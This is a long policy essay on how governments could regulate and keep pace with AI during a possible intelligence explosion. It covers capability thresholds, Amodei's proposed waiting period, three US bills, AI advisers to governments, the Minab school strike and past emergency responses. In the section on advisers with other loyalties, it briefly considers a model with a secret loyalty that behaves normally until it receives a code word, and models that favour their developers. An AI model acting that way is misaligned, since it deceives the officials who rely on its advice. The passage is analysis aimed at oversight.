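A threshold needs a measure that companies and officials both trust, and in late 2026 the leading developers disagreed about which to use. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

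To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each token that comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

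Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It changes smoothly as models improve, whereas an exam stops being informative once models answer every question correctly. Perplexity also takes little compute to calculate, and developers have long used it to track training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This training can make a model much better at running experiments or writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could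 go on automating its research.

A perplexity score also can't easily express "how far AI exceeds human ability". *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that could do very little of a researcher's job. Someone would still have to work out which scores correspond to which dangerous abilities, and do so again whenever training methods changed.

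Training compute is a simpler measure, but it has a similar problem. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses that figure to define a frontier model. Legislators chose it in 2025, and by 2026 better algorithms had let a leading developer do frontier work below it.

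The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group prefers such caps to blocking models that reach certain capabilities. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and inspectors can count chips more easily than measure intelligence. But they would have to distinguish research from customer work on the same machines. A fixed cap would also restrict companies less as training became more efficient. If efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, the same chips could do more than six times as much training after a year.

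Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but they do not rule out using it alongside other measures. A law could apply when any one of perplexity, research compute or performance on long research tasks crossed its limit. Developers would find it harder to game all three measures than one, but there would be more false alarms.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines a law based on five principles. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The other two principles are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a way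 to moderate the pace of AI across the industry.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that under Amodei's proposal the government could block internal training and deployment as well as public releases if the risk was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants in order to protect against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgements will be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

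The speed limit is the most specific part of Amodei's proposal. He defines full self-improvement as models building their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding. Companies already use AI for many smaller research jobs, so he needs to draw a line somewhere between the two. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, but his wording gives it no power to shorten it. This would make the rule somewhat harder to weaken under pressure, although Congress could always amend it.

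Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and that America's lead is much shorter. Amodei therefore wants a law to allow enough time to take each step carefully, while Lifland wants it to delay the most dangerous steps until researchers know how to survive them.

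The plan is stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers in October. *Politico* obtained the draft, and its threshold for blocking a model was more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. The November essay's standard is "unacceptable risk to the public", which covers more cases but leaves more to the judgment of the official who applies it.

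Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of best practice far from adequate for superintelligence.

### The three bills

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

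Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has been under discussion the longest. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described an earlier version as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. That version had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, who is not formally on the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and its allies told Senate leaders that they would accept nothing less than mandatory standards set by the government. The revised bill falls short of that demand because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

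Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources it uses to develop frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, announced their plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,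 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. They had a discussion draft about two weeks later.

| Proposal | Trigger | Authority | Power to block | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | New frontier training or internal use; a significant rise in capability starts the wait | A qualified agency, with official or licensed testers | Releases, training and internal use | No date; needs a law |
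| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator, with independent testers | Dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | After enactment, once the regulator is working |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | New Commerce regulator, with independent testers | Any release without approval | After enactment, once the regulator is working |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment; growth in capabilities or inputs | Commerce Secretary and CAISI, with evaluators inside companies | Releases; emergency halts; limits on pace | Emergency halts almost at once; most measures after 18 months |

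Rules that apply only when a model is publicly released would not be enough in an intelligence explosion. A developer could use a model to build several successors before applying to sell any of them, so the regulator might receive its first application after most of the acceleration was over. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan avoid this problem because they also cover internal use.

### A commission or a select committee

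Some people think Congress needs help before it can choose among such bills. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public-interest groups and independent experts. They would consider what government should do, what new abilities it needs, how to hold developers responsible, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent.

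Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, draws on her experience leading the Markle Foundation after the September 11 attacks. The foundation convened a task force in April 2002 because no government commission existed yet. Within six months the task force had a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information, and agencies began to carry it out while the official 9/11 Commission was still working. Because the task force was private, its speed is better evidence that experts can prepare plans without waiting for Congress than that a congressional commission would be fast. Baird would also require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies without waiting for the commission's report.

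In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank Center for American Progress recommends a temporary committee of House and Senate members to address automated AI research. Unlike a commission, which can only advise, its members could write a bill and vote for it. Congress can promise the bill a quick vote without amendments, as it did for the deficit committee of 2011. That committee had less than four months to reach a deal, and it failed because its members, drawn equally from both parties, could not agree on tax and spending. A select committee removes procedural delays, so it is most useful if its members already broadly agree.

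### What could work in time

All of these proposals must first get through Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she believes Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

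If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January, which would be extraordinarily quick, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028. If companies fully automated AI research on the day the President signed the bill, the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation would arrive a month before the measures took effect. But full automation may be further off. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, so a law passed at once might still take effect before the steepest part of an explosion. A commission would use up that margin. If Congress created one in January, received its report in July and passed a bill six months later with the same 18-month delay, the rules would begin in July 2029.

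Once in force, Amodei's waiting period would apply to each new model automatically, without an emergency decision. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company maintained it throughout. The company's six-week delay to its next large training run would gain only two or three days, because its other research continues.

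The 90-day wait would gain more time after full automation. In Chan and colleagues' model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^0.39. If researchers could use only models at least 90 days old, the rate at time t would depend on A at t minus 90 days. With everything else unchanged, this would delay the tenfold pace from about month 17 to about month 25. Eight months is a long time in an emergency, but progress would still accelerate. The delay would be shorter if a company avoided the wait through many small updates.

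If progress ran at ten times its usual pace, the government would have to act within six days to keep the loss to two months' worth of progress, and only a power to stop work immediately could meet that limit. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary that power almost as soon as it became law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes an earlier proposal, from July, to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. But most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would start 18 months after its emergency powers. If the inspectors and reporting duties were among them, then for a year and a half the Secretary could order a halt within hours but would depend largely on the companies to learn that one was needed. Congress could reduce that risk by starting the reporting duties first,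 since companies can send figures they already collect long before the government hires inspectors to work in their offices.

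## The view that AI can help governments keep pace

An official with the power to halt AI research within hours still has to work out when to use that power. AI might help with this, because much of a government's work is reading reports, forecasting and drafting. If officials' understanding of events improved as fast as AI did, they could cope with much faster change.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that honest and highly capable AI advisers could greatly improve public decisions, including decisions about AI. He used the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, describing what such advisers would have changed at each stage.

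### Shulman's pandemic example

Years before the COVID-19 outbreak, experts knew that pandemics recur and that a coronavirus might well cause the next one, but governments spent little on prevention. An adviser would have multiplied the yearly chance of a pandemic by its cost. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, so even a 1 per cent annual chance of a repeat means an expected loss of $100 billion a year. He thinks spending on this scale would have been worthwhile and would probably have prevented the pandemic, partly by paying for a global network to detect new diseases. But at a 1 per cent chance, spending $100 billion a year breaks even only if it removes the whole risk.

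In Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down the first COVID-19 cases, since a panic could damage their careers. With AI, leaders in Beijing could have pieced together the scattered local reports and forecast what an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the economy and the party's reputation. Local officials would have had their own AI advice. Following it would have protected them from blame, so they would have had less reason to play down the cases.

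Earlier detection would have given other countries a chance to stop flights and trace contacts, and AI could have checked whether the tracing was good enough. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. An adviser the President trusted could have told him how this would affect the epidemic and his chances of re-election, and recommended that he overrule the agency.

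Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, was large by historical standards. Shulman thinks spending at least ten times more would have been worthwhile. He says European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they "saved". Officials feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed, and had less to gain personally from saving lives by moving faster. If everyone knew that a trusted AI recommended the purchase, a politician would run a bigger risk by ignoring it.

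AI could also have identified what was delaying challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner. Shulman mentions quibbles over producing a suitable version of the virus, and committees that went home for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier. A President who wanted a vaccine quickly would then have known which rule to waive or which person to replace. Later, an AI built by people whom conservatives trusted could have shown them that refusing vaccines was killing a disproportionate number of conservatives.

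### Why leaders would listen

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some social questions can't be answered without experiments, that many people would distrust an AI however good its record, and that politics is about power as well as truth. Shulman replied that some people already forecast events better than others, so forecasting is a skill AI could improve on. He argued that leaders wouldn't have to persuade the whole public before acting. They want results that keep them in office, and their allies could build or audit an AI for them. AI could also provide the expert staff to track an order as it passes down through the bureaucracy.

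Getting political opponents to trust the same answer would take more work. Shulman suggests that computer scientists from each side train models only to predict accurately, then examine the models' internals to find which claims they represent as true. If models from rival camps gave the same answers, people without technical skills would have a reason to believe them, much as they can trust scientists of different religions who agree about the age of the dinosaurs.

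The pandemic example benefits from hindsight, because everyone now knows which vaccines worked. An honest adviser in February 2020 could only have offered probabilities. At several of these points human experts were already giving good advice, but Shulman thinks politicians couldn't tell which experts to believe. An AI adviser's main advantage would therefore be credibility, which has to come from a track record. A model can be trained on forecasts about millions of workers' careers, but as Shulman notes, there is only one history of the world economy. Forecasting an intelligence explosion would be harder still, since nobody has seen one. Shulman proposes giving a model only old data, such as everything known in 1900, and checking whether it predicts later discoveries.

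### The adoption gap

AI advice can help governments only if officials have access to it. In Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the gap was widening. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense held 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, although it has historically accounted for a minority of federal spending on information technology. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

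Those figures stop in early 2025. Since then the Pentagon's AI budget has grown sharply, and the armed forces have adopted AI much faster. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its battlefield data platform, the Maven Smart System, a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A government can evidently adopt AI quickly when it has the money and a military reason. But civilian agencies would do most of the overseeing of AI companies, and the Pentagon's growth doesn't show that those agencies have caught up.

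Vaintrob gives several reasons for the delay. Agencies have too few technical staff, old computer systems and purchasing rules that slow them down. Much of their data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper. An official who tries something new gets little reward if it works and may be blamed if it fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that civil servants in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models.

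These delays would matter more as AI progress sped up. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, an agency that took a year to approve each new model would be behind the companies it oversees by as much progress as now takes ten years.

Vaintrob's main remedies would make adoption faster and safer. Agencies could accept one another's security approvals instead of repeating them, pay technical staff more, and organize their data. She wants a few strong safeguards, automated where possible, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis. She also recommends testing AI before agencies use it for high-stakes work, and keeping staff who can take over if it fails.

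Vaintrob worries most about a government that adopts AI slowly for years and then rushes after a crisis, when models are more dangerous and fewer companies may be left to choose from. To prepare for that, experts outside government could form standby teams that agencies could borrow at short notice, and build ready-to-install tools. She also wants plans for a government that never catches up, such as private auditors or institutions in other countries that could do some of its work.

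### What can wait for better AI

Some people would leave most of these problems to superintelligence. They argue that if it is aligned with human interests, it can solve them, and if it isn't, no other preparation will matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They think searching for drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and that dangers from nanotechnology will probably come late enough for advanced AI to help. But they think other problems need work now, for two reasons.

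Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A small group might use AI of only middling ability to seize a country, and the group would then control a later superintelligence. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it was good enough to help governments deal with the problem.

In other cases the chance to act disappears. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials who take office before an explosion may still be there when it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal between the United States and China to share power and benefits, whoever builds superintelligence first. While neither knows who will win, both may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share, and even a perfect AI adviser could not restore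 the bargain.

Getting useful AI to officials even a few months earlier could therefore make a large difference during an intelligence explosion. The same reasoning supports slowing the most dangerous research once good AI advisers exist, since officials could use the extra time to consult them. Shulman also thinks a pause would achieve more late in the process than early, but for different reasons. He expects safety work to matter most then, and clear evidence of danger to make political support easier to find.

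### Which delays AI can shorten

AI could reduce the time a government spends on analysis when it responds, but not the waiting periods that the law requires. Better analysis also doesn't always change votes. A legislator may understand a bill well and still oppose it because it would hurt a local employer.

In the earlier example of a two-month lag, if analysis takes half of that time and AI makes it instantaneous, the lag falls to one month. In that month, AI progressing at ten times today's pace would still make as much progress as it now makes in ten months. To meet the six-day limit, governments would have to fit all the voting, consultation and physical work into those six days.

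Disagreement is a less clear case because many political disputes are partly about facts. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with the AI model GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Better forecasts could narrow the dispute over whether AI research is about to run away. People could still disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical progress, or which companies should bear the cost of a pause. One reader of Vaintrob's essay objected that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the competence. Vaintrob answered that they need both and are not on course to have the competence.

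Distrust could even lengthen the delay. If each party had its own AI and the two gave different advice, officials would have a new argument to settle before acting. Shulman's plan for independently trained models might eventually prevent this, but the parties would have to build and compare those models before the emergency.

### Advisers with other loyalties

The companies that governments most need to oversee also build the best models. Shulman himself notes that an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt an answer that suits OpenAI. Such bias could be unintentional, but if it were deliberate, it would be hard to find. A model with a secret loyalty, which Davidson and colleagues fear, might behave normally until it received a code word. Shulman compares this to software such as Windows, in which foreign security agencies cannot be sure of finding every hidden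 flaw.

He expects the problem to be fairly easy to solve once AI science is mature and every country can train its own adviser. The hard period comes earlier, when one company or country is well ahead. The others can't build an equally good model to check its advice, and the leader won't want to hand over its model for inspection, because that would give away its advantage. An intelligence explosion would produce this situation. Governments could ask several companies' models the same question and compare the answers, which would reveal a bias that only one of them had, but not a bias toward an interest the companies share, such as avoiding regulation altogether.

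Dependence could also make a government less willing to act, because suspending a model that officials relied on for their daily work would disrupt their own offices. Vaintrob takes this risk seriously, citing the government's existing dependence on Microsoft, but she thinks companies would find it even easier to influence agencies with no AI expertise of their own.

A more capable state can also do more harm. In several of Shulman's examples, the AI adviser persuades the President by explaining how to win re-election. This works well when voters want what is good for them and can see who provided it. But the same adviser could also help a leader who would gain from hiding a failure or weakening an opponent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest designing advisers that refuse to serve a politician's narrow self-interest, though a leader could then choose a more compliant one. Shulman suggests having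 different political factions jointly audit the AI systems that run the state, and requiring a supermajority to change the principles those systems follow. He also suggests holding elections more often while technology is changing so fast, which would probably require a constitutional amendment in the United States.

### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen when AI speeds up some steps of a decision more than others. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This averages one every 86 seconds, although planners had chosen many of the targets long before. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab was hit that day. Reports of the number killed there range from about 120 children to Iranian state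 media's count of 168 children and 14 adults.

The building had once been part of a naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, opened public entrances and painted a sports field outside. Just Security reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base in 2026, and that officers used the old record without checking it against current images. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

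Journalists disagree about how much AI contributed to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the school probably came from a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that Claude's part in Maven was to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

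Later reports put more of the blame on how people used the system. In July The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". In September IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly cited outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and over-reliance on Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

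These accounts are partly compatible. People could have entered the wrong information years earlier, and others could have trusted it too readily because a fast system presented it. If CNN's sources are right, the software gave the kind of honest warning that Shulman hopes AI advisers would give, and people under pressure ignored it. Those advisers would be far better than Maven at explaining why a warning mattered, but they would be advising people under the same pressure. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

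The investigation has moved much more slowly than the strikes. By 11 March investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). They submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay after that to the need to examine failures going back years. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. They were still unpublished on 26 November.

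Nine months had passed without a public explanation. The military may have corrected its procedures privately in that time, but Hudson points out that no rule requires it, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, bring in an independent auditor or publicly explain what happened.

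## How fast and how well governments acted in past emergencies

People who expect governments to fail in an intelligence explosion and people who expect forceful action each pick the past emergencies that suit their view. Krakovna and Soares point to the weeks that governments wasted in early 2020 and to the gain-of-function research that continued afterwards. Schubert and Aschenbrenner cite lockdowns, wartime economies and the Manhattan Project.

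It is fairer to set conditions first and accept the cases that meet them. Suppose a case counts only if an event with a known date alerted a national government to the danger, ordinary procedures were too slow to deal with it, and outsiders have had several years to judge the result. At least six well-known responses qualify, and half of them were responses to COVID-19.

| Response | Trigger | First major measures | Days from trigger | Later judgement |
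|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Central bank loan to the insurer AIG, 16 September; $700 billion law, 3 October | 1; 18 | Helped to halt the panic at a modest final cost |
| New Zealand, COVID-19 | First case, 28 February 2020 | Border closure, 19 March; lockdown, 25 March | 20; 26 | Saved lives despite poor preparation |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | New surveillance law, 26 October | 45 | Led to a phone-records programme that was unlawful and of little use |
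| UK, COVID-19 | First cases, 31 January 2020 | Distancing advice, 16 March; lockdown, 23 March | 45; 52 | Too late, and late again that autumn |
| US vaccine programme | Virus genome published, 10 January 2020 | Operation Warp Speed, 15 May; first authorisation, 11 December | 126; 336 | Fast and effective, with a slow start to vaccinations |
| Manhattan Project | Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, 11 October 1939 | Army sets up the project, 13 August 1942 | 1,037 | Built the bomb, but after the German threat had gone |

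These conditions leave out dangers that governments ignored, so the six cases make governments look quicker than they are. The response times also depend on when the count starts. Money markets first froze in August 2007, and counting from then makes the bank rescue one of the slower responses. With AI, there may never be an event that marks the start as clearly as the failure of Lehman Brothers did.

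### Britain's lost month

Britain's slow initial response to COVID-19 is unusually well documented because a public inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could compel ministers to hand over private messages. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments in the UK knew that up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and that their system for testing people and tracing contacts was inadequate. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until March, according to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*.

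Existing public health law let ministers act quickly, but they lacked information and a suitable plan. There was so little testing that they could not tell how far the virus had spread, and it was not clear until 13 March that there were several times more cases than they had thought. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* adds that the health department had given misleading assurances about its readiness. The department's plan was for influenza, and nobody had worked out how to run or end a lockdown.

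The government could not make up for this in a few weeks by spending more. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, compares the £287 million budget of Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, with the £37 billion the government later allocated to testing and tracing.

Barker explains in *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* that some of the scientists also opposed moving early, because they thought the public might tire of restrictions that began too soon and lasted too long. Politicians ignoring experts therefore doesn't fully explain the delay, and better access to scientific advice would not have been enough to prevent it.

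Hallett is harsher about the governments' response in the autumn, when they had better data, more tests and ample warning of a second wave. England introduced a limit of six people at social gatherings and then local tiers of restrictions, neither of which was likely to work. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions, but it waited until 23 October to impose them. Scotland responded to local outbreaks quickly and strictly, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. All four governments could draw on the same UK-wide scientific advice, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why three were slower.

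### What a week's delay cost

The inquiry's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model simulates people catching the virus, becoming infectious, and recovering or dying, and it represents care homes and hospitals separately from the wider community. Knock and colleagues fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies in each of England's seven health service regions, then changed the lockdown date and reran the model.

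Starting the lockdown a week earlier would have cut the estimated deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, and starting it a week later would have raised them to 132,800. Extending it by two weeks at the end would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, far fewer than starting a week earlier, when infections were still multiplying.

The 95 per cent interval for deaths under the earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have prevented as few as 10,000 deaths or as many as 33,000. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

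In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised the inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" the number of deaths, which it considered too certain (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The regulator had also checked with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, and learned that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ben Connah replied for the inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by its conclusion about timing (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

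The correction matters because Hallett thinks that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by taking all the measures a week late, so it does not show how many an earlier compulsory lockdown would have prevented on its own. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also modelled starting both kinds of measure a week earlier. It estimated that about 34,000 fewer people would have died and that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. If that is right, acting a week earlier would have reduced the harm from the restrictions as well as from the virus.

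Some statisticians object to the emphasis on urgency. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that official presentations tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risk from the restrictions. Hallett accepts that lockdowns did lasting damage to children's lives, mental health and the treatment of other illnesses, but argues that the delay left ministers with no milder option.

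### New Zealand's earlier start

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a national lockdown on 23 March 2020, the same day as Boris Johnson in Britain. New Zealand had 102 known cases and no deaths at the time, while Britain had more than 300 deaths. New Zealand could act earlier in its epidemic partly because the virus arrived four weeks later than in Britain, when hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed. As a remote island country, it could also close its borders more easily.

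New Zealand then eliminated the virus for long periods. According to RNZ (2026), both reports of the country's royal commission found that this strategy saved lives but that the country was poorly prepared. The commission concluded that fuller plans "should have been in preparation much earlier". The New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry COVID-19 Lessons Learned (2026) describes how the task became much harder from 2021, when more transmissible variants arrived and people grew tired of restrictions. The Guardian's *New Zealand Covid response among world’s best but ‘scars’ remain, inquiry finds* reports that the inquiry's overall verdict was favourable. A government that acts early can do well for a while without a good plan, but New Zealand needed one once the virus changed.

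### Exponential growth bias

British ministers had advisers who could calculate how fast infections would multiply, but many people find such figures hard to imagine. Because of exponential growth bias, people tend to underestimate compounding. When something grows by a fixed percentage each day, they picture it growing by something closer to a fixed amount.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Their subjects were 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the test took place in the last week of March 2020, during Switzerland's shutdown. The students read about a country with 974 infections and had to answer without a calculator. One group learned that infections were growing by 26 per cent a day and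 had to estimate the total after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million (974 × 1.26³⁰). The median answer was 15,000, and 90 per cent of the group guessed too low.

Different wording made the answers much more accurate. Other students read that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median answer was higher, at 256,000. When students were asked how long it would take to reach a million infections, their median answer was 30 days, which is correct.

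The wording also changed how useful students thought countermeasures would be. Handwashing and distancing would have cut daily growth in the imaginary country to 9 per cent and prevented about 986,000 infections within the month. Students who saw growth rates gave a median estimate of 8,600 infections prevented. Students who saw doubling times were asked how much time the measures would gain, and their median answer of 50 days was again correct.

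Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that practical help worked better. They told Americans that cases were doubling every three days and asked them to forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. People who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than people who guessed the final number directly, and they were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

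These experiments may exaggerate the problem in government, because ministers don't have to guess without a calculator. But the British inquiry heard that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, wrote in his notes that Johnson was "bamboozled" by it. An adviser who wanted such a minister to act on AI would do better to say how many weeks remained before AI gained a dangerous capability than to give the capability's growth rate.

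The pace of AI progress could mislead even officials who understand exponential growth, because in Chan and colleagues' calculation each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. An official who saw quality double in the first 4.5 months after full automation, and expected it to grow by the same amount every 4.5 months, would predict a fivefold improvement by month 17. One who expected it to keep doubling every 4.5 months would predict a fourteenfold improvement. The calculation gives nine doublings by then, which is an improvement of more than 500-fold.

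Governments would still have more time per doubling than they had in March 2020. Even the ninth doubling in the calculation takes about 15 days, while American COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days that month.

### A vaccine in eleven months

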